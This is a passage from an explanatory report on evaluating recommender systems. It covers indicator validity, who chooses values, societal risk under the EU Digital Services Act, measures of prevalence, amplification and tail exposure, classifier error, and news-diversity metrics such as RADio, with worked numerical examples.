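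| Measure | Newest first | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw a story about the vote | 60% | 40% |
| Outlets seen by each of those users | 2 | 3 |
| Correct answers: users who saw a story | 80% | 90% |
| Correct answers: users who did not | 30% | 30% |
| Correct answers: all users | 60% | 54% |

People who see the story get more sources and learn more, yet users as a whole know less about the vote because fewer of them see anything about it. An evaluator who quizzed only readers would conclude that the ranker had helped. Even the last row leaves out the shopkeeper, who does not use the app, so testing the whole public would require surveying residents.

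Each link in such a chain rests on assumptions. Stray and colleagues consider a news service that tries to increase tolerance between political camps by showing more varied articles. Raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and a model learns to predict their judgements. The plan can work only if users currently see too little variety and seeing more makes them more tolerant. The evidence on both points is mixed, so the service also has to check whether tolerance increases, for example by surveying users about affective polarization.

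### Whether an indicator measures what it is named for

An indicator has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which adapts the World Values Survey into a test for language models, treats two threats to validity as central. An indicator can miss part of the construct, as a knowledge test would if it asked only about elections. It can also reflect something unrelated to it. Stray and colleagues give the example of time spent on an article, which would overstate older users' satisfaction if they read more slowly.

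Schirmer and colleagues identify a clear failure in a measure called user popularity deviation. It sorts items into low, medium and high popularity, then calculates how far the mix in a user's recommendations differs from the mix in that user's history. Here is how it scores two lists of ten songs for an imaginary user, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Low | Medium | High | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
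| User's history | 2 | 6 | 2 | |
| List A | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| List B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.12 |

List A is too popular for this user and List B is too obscure, but both get the same score because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. That may be acceptable when measuring how well a list fits a user's taste, but it is a serious flaw when measuring popularity bias, because a company could move this user from List A to List B without changing the score.

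A similar check reveals a problem in the formula for fairness among producers that Felfernig and colleagues propose. It divides the average gap in exposure between two producers by the largest gap. The result is 0.2 if one of ten producers gets 1,000 exposures and the others get none, but it is also 0.2 if one gets 101 and the others get 100 each. An evaluator can find faults like this in a few minutes, without user data, by inventing two cases that should clearly differ and calculating the indicator for both.

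Other checks need real people. A knowledge test should give similar results when someone retakes it soon afterwards, agree with established tests of news knowledge, and measure more than years of schooling. For diversity, Zangerle and Bauer cite research in which the diversity users perceived did not always match the calculated diversity, so the evaluator has to decide whether users' impressions matter.

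An indicator can also stop being valid once a company has a reason to raise it. If the app's staff knew the quiz topics in advance, they could promote stories on those topics, and scores would rise even if residents were no better informed about anything else.

### Who should choose the values

Stray and colleagues say there is no widely agreed process for deciding which values a recommender system should serve. The company's product teams usually choose the metrics. This has advantages, because the teams know the system and have the data, and engineers are unlikely to act on a metric they consider useless. But the company also profits more from some choices of metric than from others. Even staff who want to consult other groups may be unable to. Research cited by Burke and colleagues found that practitioners had little leeway to do so.

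Users have a strong claim to decide, because the feed takes up their time and attention, and they know their own aims better than a company does. But most never change their settings, and some may choose things that harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should show dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder who wants to see them. Users may also misunderstand what a system is for. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' beliefs about a system's objectives differed substantially from its actual ones. A panel of users with time to study the issue could correct such misunderstandings but would still represent only users.

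The shopkeeper has no say under either arrangement. People whom a system disadvantages often know about harms that others overlook, and it seems unfair not to consult them. Consultation can work on a small scale. Stray and colleagues describe a project in which representatives of the groups involved helped design a system that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. But a national news feed affects almost everyone, so someone has to decide who speaks for whom, and well-organised groups may dominate. Consultation can also reveal a disagreement without resolving it, as it did in the discussions about the charter archive.

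Experts can judge things that most people cannot observe for themselves, such as whether a health claim is true or whether a population is becoming less informed. Newspaper editors have long chosen stories on the public's behalf, and many scholars argue that designers of news recommenders have a similar responsibility. But knowing the effects of a choice does not give someone the authority to make it for others. An epidemiologist's estimate of how many people a false claim will harm does not determine how much freedom of expression to give up to prevent that harm.

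Law has a democratic basis where voters elect the legislators, and it can force a company to measure something it would rather ignore. But most legal lists of risks cover only harms, which is not enough to decide what a news app should show. A German law goes further and requires platforms to meet certain content-diversity obligations. Legal terms can also be hard to apply. The draft of the EU's Digital Services Act required platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, but a real system has hundreds of interacting components, and it was unclear which ones counted. Governments may also be tempted to choose values that favour themselves, especially for news.

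No single party has a convincing claim to the whole decision, so several should share it. Law can set the minimum, users and other affected people can say which effects matter to them, experts can design the indicators, and the company can supply data and explain the costs. Each group should then check that the indicators reflect what it meant, as Burke and colleagues recommend. Some conflicts will remain, so the evaluator should record who made the final choice and who objected.

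### What to write down before collecting data

The resulting specification can be short. The evaluator should date it and give a copy to someone outside the project, so that any later change is visible. For the news app, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the new ranker |
| Baseline | The newest-first feed |
| People included | App users and local reporters |
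| People left out | Residents without the app, who need a separate survey |
| Value and construct | An informed public: users know the main facts about council decisions |
| Main indicator | Share of quiz questions answered correctly by all users, whether or not they saw a story |
| Level | Systemic |
| Supporting indicators | Reach and source mix |
| Data sources | Random survey, exposure records and editors' ratings |
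| Validity checks | Invented test cases, a repeat quiz for some users and a review of the questions by residents |
| Result that would matter | A difference of at least three percentage points in correct answers |
| Guardrail (a limit on another measure) | Local reporters' total readership must not fall by more than 5% |
| Who chose | A panel of users and reporters, with the company's objections attached |

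## Measuring societal risk

The specification for the news app starts from the city's goal of having more residents know what their council has decided, while a risk assessment starts from a harm people want to reduce. Before measuring anything, the evaluator names the harm and who suffers it, and writes out how the ranking could lead to it. European law requires the largest platforms to assess such risks but leaves most of the method to them.

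### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires an independent audit of their compliance with these and other duties.

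The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression; elections, civic discourse and public security; and public health, minors, wellbeing and gender-based violence. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that topics this broad and ambiguous could cover a huge range of policy issues. Child sexual abuse material has a legal definition and databases of known images to check against, but civic discourse has no legal definition or comparable database.

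The audits may not make up for this. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, expected Article 37 auditors to focus on whether a platform had carried out a risk assessment and give much less attention to whether the assessment was valid. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), the auditor is an organisation that the audited company has contracted, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Article 40 provides a separate check by letting approved researchers request platform data.

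Companies published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). A European board of regulators later issued an overview of the most prominent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society groups.

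The European Commission has since challenged the quality of two companies' assessments. On February 6 it took the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (European Commission press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok rejected this (Daher, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). On July 10 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's Instagram and Facebook (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, 2026). That finding imposed no penalty, and Meta could respond before any final decision (PPC Land, *Meta faces 6% turnover fine*, 2026).

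In both cases the Commission objected to the assessment as well as the features, so a platform can't defend itself by saying it has no data on a harm. But the Commission treated the recommender system as one of several features that act together, and its findings don't show how much of the alleged harm would disappear if the ranking alone changed.

### Writing the path from ranking to harm

"Does TikTok damage mental health?" is too broad to test. Meßmer and Degeling propose breaking such a question into scenarios that specify who is affected, their characteristics, the harm they suffer, how the platform is involved, and what wider effect might follow. In their example, TikTok's For You feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a person in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. This might worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults.

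Planning, which includes bringing in platform staff, affected people and researchers, comes before the scenarios in their audit method. Measurement and a written evaluation come after. A scenario is still only a hypothesis, and each link in it needs its own evidence:

| Link in the path | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The person watches a sad video to the end, and the ranker treats this as interest | Test accounts that differ only in which videos they finish |
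| The feed then shows many videos about self-harm | Exposure records for real users, with labels on the videos |
| The person's mental health gets worse | An experiment, or repeated surveys with a comparison group |
| More young adults need help | Health statistics, with other causes ruled out |

Meßmer and Degeling warn against treating evidence for the second link as evidence for the third. The spread of a kind of content doesn't prove that it changed anyone's wellbeing. The same caution applies to politics. A Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, cited by Li and Gao, reduced how much like-minded content people saw but did not measurably change their attitudes.

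Societal risk may also arise from parts of a recommender system other than the ranking formula. In 2016, Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, which gave the ranker a new kind of data. The company weighted each reaction five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and Meßmer and Degeling write that users then received less problematic content. An evaluator who examined only the formula or only the reaction buttons could have missed how the two worked together.

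### Prevalence and amplification

The first number is prevalence, the share of all exposures that are harmful. If user $u$ has $v_u$ views in total, of which $h_u$ are of harmful posts, then

$$P = \frac{\sum_u h_u}{\sum_u v_u}$$

Suppose a ranker serves 5,000 users who each view 200 posts. If 2,000 of those million views are of harmful posts, prevalence is 0.2%.

Large platforms already publish figures like this. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* reviews them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commissioned the review from the research company Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023). YouTube publishes the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, which it estimates by having people review a random sample of videos. Because the rate counts only views of videos that break YouTube's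 rules, it misses harmful videos that the rules allow.

Amplification compares exposure under the ranker with exposure under a baseline:

$$A = \frac{\text{harmful views per user under the ranker}}{\text{harmful views per user under the baseline}}$$

Suppose the same 5,000 people would view only 160 posts each on a newest-first feed, with 1,200 harmful views in total. Harmful views per user rise from 0.24 on the newest-first feed to 0.40 under the ranker, so amplification is 1.67. Prevalence rises less, from 0.15% to 0.2%, a ratio of 1.33. The two ratios differ because the ranker also keeps people on the app for longer. Researchers who see only a fixed number of posts from each feed can calculate only the prevalence ratio, and will miss any harm that comes from extra viewing.

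A ratio is also hard to interpret without the starting level. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed, and their share was 14.2% higher in relative terms in the For You feed (interval 9.1% to 19.8%), which adds about 54,000 political posts per million views. A rare kind of post whose share tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% would have a much larger ratio but add only 200 posts per million views.

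The same audit found that the For You feed contained significantly more toxic and polarizing posts. The increase in polarizing posts was larger for left-leaning users (36.9%) than for right-leaning users. The feed raised the share of right-leaning posts by a similar amount for both groups, which suggests that X promotes right-leaning posts in general rather than matching posts to each user's politics. Li and Gao list other audits that found X amplified toxic posts or low-credibility sources, and Milli and colleagues found more hostility in Twitter's ranked timeline in 2023.

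Epstein and colleagues, whose study of X appeared in August 2026, estimated which values made a post more likely to be promoted, rather than scoring posts for hostility. Conservation, a cluster that includes tradition, security and obeying rules, had the strongest effect. Its coefficient of 0.133 was about four times that for openness to change (0.034). X demoted posts that expressed self-transcendence, which includes caring for others and protecting nature (−0.054), and self-enhancement (−0.036).

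None of those values is harmful in itself. A post about obeying the law may be friendly, and an attack on a polluter may express concern for nature. The study is therefore only loosely relevant to civic discourse, and citing it as a measure of hostile content would be a mistake.

### What the baseline changes

Amplification depends on the baseline as much as on the ranker. In this invented case, the ranker's prevalence is 0.2% throughout:

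| Baseline | Prevalence under the baseline | Ratio | What the ratio shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 0.15% | 1.33 | The effect of the whole feed, including posts from strangers |
| Random posts from the ranker's own candidates | 0.10% | 2.00 | The effect of the order alone |
| The previous ranker | 0.25% | 0.80 | The effect of the latest update |

Depending on the baseline, a critic could truthfully report that the ranker doubles harmful exposure, while the company could truthfully report that the same ranker cuts harmful exposure by a fifth. The dated specification should therefore state the baseline. An evaluator should usually report results against at least two baselines, including a newest-first feed for the regulator and the previous ranker for the engineer approving an update.

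Pattrn notes that a newest-first feed favours people in nearby time zones as well as frequent posters. Such a feed on today's X is also a poor guide to a world without rankers, because users found many of the accounts they follow through recommendations, and posters have learned what the ranker rewards. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) approached this problem by modelling how people would find items with and without a recommender. The two models produced very different outcomes for individuals and for society, but the realism of the model without recommendations depends on its assumptions about how people search.

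When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a control group on the old feed, which gave it a better comparison than most outsiders can get. Huszár and colleagues, whose work Meßmer and Degeling describe, used this group to show that ranking amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. A platform has to set aside such a group at launch, because nobody can recreate it years later.

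### How exposure is spread over people

Two rankers could both produce the 2,000 harmful views among 5,000 users in the earlier example. Ranker A shows one harmful post to each of 2,000 people, while Ranker B shows 100 to each of 20 people, which is half of everything each of them sees.

| Measure | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Users who saw any harmful post | 40% | 0.4% |
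| Most harmful posts seen by one user | 1 | 100 |
| 99th percentile of harmful posts per user | 1 | 0 |
| Average among the most exposed 1% of users | 1 | 40 |

The fourth row is a trap. Percentiles are a common way to describe the upper tail, meaning the most exposed people, but the 20 people are less than 1% of users, so the 99th percentile falls just below them. It makes Ranker B look completely safe. The last row avoids this by averaging over everyone in the tail. For $N$ users and a chosen share $q$, such as 0.01, this tail exposure is

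$$T_q = \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{top }q} h_u$$

It is worth reporting for two or three values of $q$, along with the share of users above a threshold that experts consider dangerous.

Which ranker is riskier depends on how the harm works. If the posts are about self-harm and the danger begins after 50 views, Ranker A puts nobody in danger and Ranker B puts 20 people in danger. If the posts advertise a poisonous fake medicine and each view has a 5% chance of persuading someone to take it, Ranker A is expected to harm 100 people and Ranker B about 20. Prevalence can't distinguish these cases, and tail exposure alone would identify the wrong ranker as riskier in the second. An evaluator therefore needs both the share of people who saw any of these posts and the average exposure in the tail, and can use the written path to decide which matters more.

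None of the published company metrics that Pattrn lists counts exposures per person. Twitter came closest, by reporting how many of the posts it removed had received fewer than 100 impressions, 100 to 1,000, or more than 1,000. These figures show how views were spread across posts, but not whether the same small group of people saw all of them.

The order in which people see content also matters. A person may move from fitness videos to dieting videos and then to ones that promote eating disorders, and a monthly average can hide the change. Pattrn describes several ways to measure such pathways. An evaluator can map which videos lead to which recommendations and count the clicks to the nearest harmful video, or can have a test account engage with harmful posts and see whether more follow. The map includes every route a user could take, so a short route to a harmful video doesn't mean that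 many people take it.

### Severity

A million views might contain insults, which are unpleasant, and videos that encourage suicide, which are far worse. One way to combine them is to give each kind $k$ a weight $s_k$, multiply by its number of views $H_k$, and divide by all views $V$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k s_k H_k}{V}$$

Suppose Ranker C shows 2,000 insults and 10 suicide videos per million views, while Ranker D shows 1,000 insults and 50 suicide videos. If an insult has a weight of 1 and a suicide video has a weight of 10, the scores per million views are 2,100 for C and 1,500 for D, so D looks safer. If a suicide video has a weight of 100 instead, the scores are 3,000 for C and 6,000 for D, so C looks safer.

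Meßmer and Degeling oppose calculations like this. The Act tells companies to consider a risk's severity and probability, and many audit methods multiply the two. Meßmer and Degeling argue that putting a number on a violation of human rights is too subjective, "even borderline cynical", and that nobody can determine the probabilities objectively. Instead, they would sort scenarios into high and normal priority based on how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, whether it can be remedied and what the platform already does about it. The fake medicine would be a high priority even if few people took it, because poisoning may be irreversible.

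Their sorting is better suited to deciding what to investigate than to choosing between C and D, which both involve a high-priority harm. For that choice, the evaluator can calculate the weight at which the two scores are equal, which is 25. A panel then has to decide only whether a suicide video is more than 25 times as bad as an insult. This is still an uncomfortable judgement, but anyone can see who made it, and most people will find the answer easy. The evaluator should report the two counts separately in any case because, as Pattrn points out, a single item of child sexual abuse material is cause for concern even though such material may account for very few views.

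### When the classifier is wrong

Nobody can read a million posts, so evaluators usually rely on a classifier, a program that labels posts as harmful or harmless. Take one that catches 90% of harmful views and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. This sounds accurate enough, but harmless views are so much more common that most of the flags are mistakes:

| | True prevalence 0.2% | After a fix: 0.1% |
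|---|---|---|
| Harmful views correctly flagged | 1,800 | 900 |
| Harmless views wrongly flagged | 9,980 | 9,990 |
| Total flagged | 11,780 | 10,890 |
| Apparent prevalence | 1.18% | 1.09% |

The classifier's estimate is almost six times the real prevalence, and only 15% of the views it flags are harmful. Worse, the measured figure has dropped by less than 8% even though the company has halved the harm.

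If the two error rates are known, a correction recovers the truth. With a detection rate $d$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and apparent prevalence $P'$,

$$P = \frac{P' - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.01178 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 0.002$$

But if the false-alarm rate is 1% and the evaluator believes it is 1.1%, the corrected figure is 0.09%, less than half the true value. If the evaluator believes it is 1.2%, the corrected figure is negative. Error rates estimated on last year's posts, or on another platform's, are very unlikely to be precise enough.

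People can check the classifier's labels. A reviewer who labels 11,000 randomly chosen views will find about 22 harmful ones, giving an error range of roughly 0.12% to 0.28% for the harmful share. Labeling 1,000 flagged views and 10,000 unflagged ones, then scaling each group up to its full size, narrows that range to roughly 0.16% to 0.24% with the same number of labels. Labeling only flagged views would take less work, but it wouldn't show what the classifier misses.

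Tail exposure can be easier to measure than prevalence. Each user gets about two false flags in 200 views, which is enough to hide the single harmful post that Ranker A shows. A user to whom Ranker B shows 100 harmful posts gets about 91 flags and stands out. However, the classifier may also repeatedly flag harmless posts shown to some users, such as someone who follows a suicide-prevention charity, so a person should check what the accounts with the most flags saw.

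A platform that assesses itself will find very few harmful posts by rerunning its moderation classifier, because the classifier has already removed the posts it recognised as prohibited. Pattrn suggests using a different and preferably more accurate classifier, user reports, surveys or tips from outside groups that know the code words people use to avoid detection. Human labels have errors too, because reviewers often interpret the same policy differently. Publishing how often reviewers agree at least shows readers how consistently they apply the category.

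### Choosing a method

Pattrn drew on interviews and workshops with 31 experts and sorted the available methods into three families:

| Family | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Counting harmful views in the platform's records | What people saw | Usually cannot show that the ranker caused it |
| Experiment | Giving two random groups different rankers | Whether a design choice changed exposure | Requires specialist staff, data and access to the platform |
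| Self-report | Diaries, or short questions at random moments | What people noticed and how they felt about it | People forget or misjudge what they saw |

This choice depends largely on access. A platform can run an A/B test, but an outside researcher has to rely on public data, test accounts or volunteers who share their feeds. Test accounts show how the ranker responds to chosen behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. Volunteers are real users, but they are seldom typical. The German project DataSkop, which collected YouTube recommendations before the 2021 election, recruited volunteers through public channels and reached some groups much more easily than others.

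Pattrn's researchers also scored each method from 1 to 10 on cost, validity and other qualities. A/B tests gave the best balance between insight and the resources required, while user reports required very few resources but were among the least informative. No method gave a lot of insight for few resources. The scores are the team's judgements, so the ranking is more useful than the exact values.

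Epstein and colleagues found that self-reports can be wrong about what a feed favours. On average, people thought that X's ranker slightly favoured their own values, with perceived correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats, but the measured correlations were both negative. Surveys are still the natural way to find out whether a feed makes people miserable, but they are a poor substitute for exposure records in determining what the feed contained.

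### Harms that no count of posts would reveal

Some risks, such as polarization, have no agreed measure because researchers disagree about what the harm is. According to the filter-bubble theory, algorithms feed people increasingly uniform content, whereas in the echo-chamber theory people seek out others who agree with them. Testing the first means holding people's own choices constant, while testing the second means studying those choices. Meßmer and Degeling write that research suggests both effects have been greatly overestimated. Citing Törnberg's work on partisan sorting, they add that contact with opposing views may itself polarize people. If so, the number of one-sided feeds would be the wrong measure of polarization risk.

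Luke Thorburn, who was the technical analyst on Pattrn's review, and co-authors have drawn attention to societal sorting as a risk of recommender systems. Sorting means people's differences increasingly line up with one another. It differs from polarization, in which people move further apart on a single issue.

Imagine a town of 100 people, half on the left and half on the right. Half prefer to cycle and half prefer to drive.

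| | Before: cycle | Before: drive | After: cycle | After: drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 25 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Right | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 |

The town has as many cyclists, drivers, left-wingers and right-wingers as before. But the correlation between politics and transport has risen from 0 to 0.8, and the chance that a randomly chosen left-winger and right-winger use the same mode of transport has dropped from 50% to 18%. The two groups now have less in common, and disputes about bike lanes have become disputes between political parties.

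A ranker could plausibly contribute to this without showing anyone a harmful post. If people with politics similar to Ana's happen to like cycling videos, collaborative filtering will recommend cycling videos to her and car videos to users on the other side. Every video could be accurate and pleasant, in which case prevalence, amplification of harmful content and tail exposure would all be zero.

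An evaluator can look for sorting by checking whether audiences for non-political subjects are becoming more politically divided, and by repeatedly surveying the same people about several parts of their lives. A rising correlation between people's politics and the other subjects they see in the exposure records would show that their feeds are separating. Showing that their tastes and friendships are separating as a result would require a comparison with people on a different ranker, and even that could miss the effect if the groups influence each other. There is also no agreed level at which sorting becomes harmful, since some of it is just people with similar interests finding one another.

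## Measuring the diversity of information people see

Claims that people's feeds are narrowing, or that two groups' feeds are becoming less alike, are about variety. Engineers usually measure variety by calculating how much the items in a list differ. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity and contrasts it with normative diversity, which is how well a selection serves a social goal, such as providing the news a democracy needs. A list can have high descriptive diversity and low normative diversity, or the reverse.

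### How varied one list is

Descriptive measures suit search engines well. Someone who searches for "orange" may want the colour, the fruit, the telecom company or the Dutch royal family (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020, *Recommenders with a mission*). A list with some of each is more likely to include what they want.

Intra-list distance (ILD) is the average distance between two items in a list. For $n$ items, with $d(i,j)$ running from 0 for identical items to 1 for completely different ones,

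$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories. If a share $p_k$ of the items belongs to category $k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when all items are in the same category and highest when they are spread equally across all categories. Catalogue coverage is the share of items that the system recommends to at least one user, though some evaluators set a higher minimum.

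Suppose the news app has 20 articles today and recommends five to Ana: two about transport and one each about hospitals, schools and sport. The distance between two articles is 0 if they share a topic and 1 otherwise. The five articles form ten pairs, and only the transport pair shares a topic, so ILD is 0.9. Entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four topics. The list covers 25% of the catalogue. If a second user also gets five articles, two of them the same as Ana's, the two lists together cover eight articles, or 40%.

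Now suppose all five articles on Ana's list take the council majority's side, including the sports article, which praises the new stadium. The table compares that list with five articles about the bike lane, of which two are in favour, two are against and one is neutral.

| Measure | Four topics, one viewpoint | One topic, three viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ILD by topic | 0.90 | 0 |
| Entropy by topic | 1.92 | 0 |
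| ILD by viewpoint | 0 | 0.80 |
| Entropy by viewpoint | 0 | 1.52 |
| Catalogue coverage | 25% | 25% |

The formulas work as easily for viewpoints as for topics, but someone has to label the viewpoints first. Developers more often compare the words in the articles. Two articles rarely share many words, so almost any list looks extremely diverse, which can make ILD almost useless for news. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) compared words this way for four neural news recommenders and got ILD scores between 0.984 and 0.990.

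### What a democracy might want from a list

Labeling items by viewpoint doesn't determine what mix of viewpoints people should see. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) uses democratic theory to describe four models of what news recommendations should do for citizens.

In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, and a recommender helps them follow their own interests. It should cover prominent issues, especially around elections, but Ana may otherwise read mostly celebrity news if she chooses. In the participatory model, citizens are expected to take an active part in their community, so everyone should hear about the council vote, though not necessarily through the same article. Prominent opinions should also get more space than rare ones.

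The goal of the deliberative model is reasoned debate, so a recommender based on it gives supporters and opponents of the bike lane equal space and favors a calm tone. The goal of the critical model is to challenge existing power, so the recommender makes room for emotional writing and for people the news usually ignores. It might first feature disabled residents who cannot safely use either the road or the new lane.

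Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues turned these models into five measures:

- Calibration compares a user's recommendations with what the user has read before, either by topic or by how difficult the text is.
- Fragmentation compares the news stories that different users receive.
- Activation measures how emotional the articles are, as a rough guide to whether they move people to act.
- Representation compares the opinions in the recommendations with a chosen mix.
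- Alternative voices measures how often people from minority or marginalised groups appear.

Fragmentation compares the stories readers see rather than the articles. If Ana reads a report about a vote and her neighbour reads an editorial about it, they share a story but no article. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) calls a group of articles about one event a story chain. A program that fails to group the report with the editorial will overstate how much the two readers' news differs.

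The models have different targets. In this table, "high" means a large difference from whatever the measure uses for comparison, and a dash means the model has no target.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration by difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
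| Representation | – | In proportion to society | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Suppose 70% of residents support a bike lane and 30% oppose it. The target split of supporting to opposing views would be 70/30 for a participatory app, 50/50 for a deliberative app and 30/70 for a critical app. A feed with a 70/30 split would therefore match the first target, miss the second by 20 percentage points and miss the third by 40.

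Vrijenhoek and colleagues hold that no model is inherently better and that each media company should choose one that suits its mission. This leaves out other groups that have a claim to share in the decision. The list of models is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders relies on a narrow set of liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism, which treats lasting political conflict as a normal part of democracy. An agonist might worry that a calm, balanced feed hides a conflict of interest between cyclists and shopkeepers.

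The targets are unsettled even within a single model. The 2020 paper's text calls for low fragmentation under the critical model because power imbalances concern the whole of society, but its table sets no target for fragmentation.

### From five measures to one formula

The five original measures were hard to compare. Calibration could range from zero to infinity and activation from −1 to 1, and only fragmentation took the order of the articles into account. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) redefined all five using the same calculation.

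RADio compares two distributions, which are lists of shares that add up to one. $Q$ describes the recommendations, for example the share that supports the bike lane. $P$ describes the comparison: the user's reading history for calibration, another user's recommendations for fragmentation, and the supply of available articles for the other three. The preferred formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which subtracts the average entropy of the two distributions from the entropy of their midpoint:

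$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Suppose half of the available articles support the bike lane and half oppose it, but 80% of the recommended articles support it. Leaving out rank weights for now, the calculation goes as follows:

| Distribution | For | Against | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply, $P$ | 50% | 50% | 1.000 |
| Recommendations, $Q$ | 80% | 20% | 0.722 |
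| Midpoint | 65% | 35% | 0.934 |

The average of the first two entropies is 0.861, so the divergence is 0.934 − 0.861, or about 0.073 bits. RADio reports the square root, 0.27, because it behaves like a distance, in that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

The score measures how far the recommendations differ from the supply, but it is not a percentage of bias. If the supply is split evenly between two viewpoints, a 60/40 list scores 0.09, and a list that excludes one viewpoint scores only 0.56. A score of 1 is possible only when the list and the supply have no viewpoints in common. An evaluator who expects scores in this example to run up to 1 would badly underestimate the imbalance behind a score of 0.5.

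Like user popularity deviation, the score ignores direction, so a list with 80% against the bike lane also scores 0.27. This matters most for alternative voices. If 10% of the people mentioned in the supply belong to a minority, a list that mentions none of them and a list in which they make up 31% both score 0.23. A high score is the goal for a critical news app, but the app could reach it by leaving out the minority it is supposed to help. The 2020 version divided the minority's relative presence by the majority's, which gives 0 for the first list and 4.0 for the second. That ratio is worth reporting alongside the RADio score.

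A low score also does not mean that a list is balanced. If 90% of the available items support the bike lane, a list in which 90% of items support it scores zero. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing recommendations with an outside standard, such as competitors' coverage or the parties' shares of seats in government.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that RADio scores are not inherently good or bad. It also uses the name "alternative voices" for a different quantity from RADio's, the variety of angles in the recommended articles compared with the user's history. Two reports can therefore use the same name for figures that measure largely different things.

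### Position and chance

By default, RADio gives the article in position $i$ a weight of $1/i$, since readers are less likely to see articles further down the list. Each category's share is the total weight of its articles divided by the total weight of all articles in the list.

In a list of five articles, four support the bike lane and one opposes it. The weights, from first position to last, are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If the opposing article comes first, it gets 44% of the total weight, and the list scores 0.05 against an evenly split supply. If it comes last, it gets 9%, and the list scores 0.40. Without weights, both orderings score 0.27. The weighted scores are more informative if people mainly read the top story, but they exaggerate the difference between the orderings if Ana usually scrolls through all five.

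Short lists also differ from the supply by chance. If a coin toss decides the viewpoint of each of five articles, the average unweighted score is 0.17, although the method has no bias. With 20 articles, the average falls to about 0.08. The 0.27 in the example should therefore be compared with the average score of random lists of the same length, not with zero.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues included random lists when they tested RADio on the Microsoft News Dataset, which records how a million users interacted with MSN News in late 2019. They suggested that the neural recommenders would suit a public broadcaster with participatory goals, which require low fragmentation. This is hard to accept because the neural recommenders scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on fragmentation, compared with 0.94 for random lists. They also stayed closer to users' usual topics than the random lists did, the opposite of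 what participatory goals require. The 2024 version uses a more convincing example, an organisation that simply wants to help people find topics they like.

That version also shows that calibration scores depend on the categories used. For the same recommendations, scores averaged around 0.6 with broad topics such as sport and around 0.8 with narrower ones such as baseball. An evaluator can compare two rankers only by using the same categories, list length and weights for both. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* offers a simplified codebase for calculating the measures, but the evaluator still has to choose these settings.

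### Where the labels come from

Publishers' databases often list an article's topics but not its viewpoints. In the test on MSN News, a program looked for politicians and parties in each article and used them as a stand-in for viewpoints. An article that names both parties may still favour one. The formula also treats all parties as equally different, so replacing a left-wing party with a similar one counts as much as replacing it with a party on the far right.

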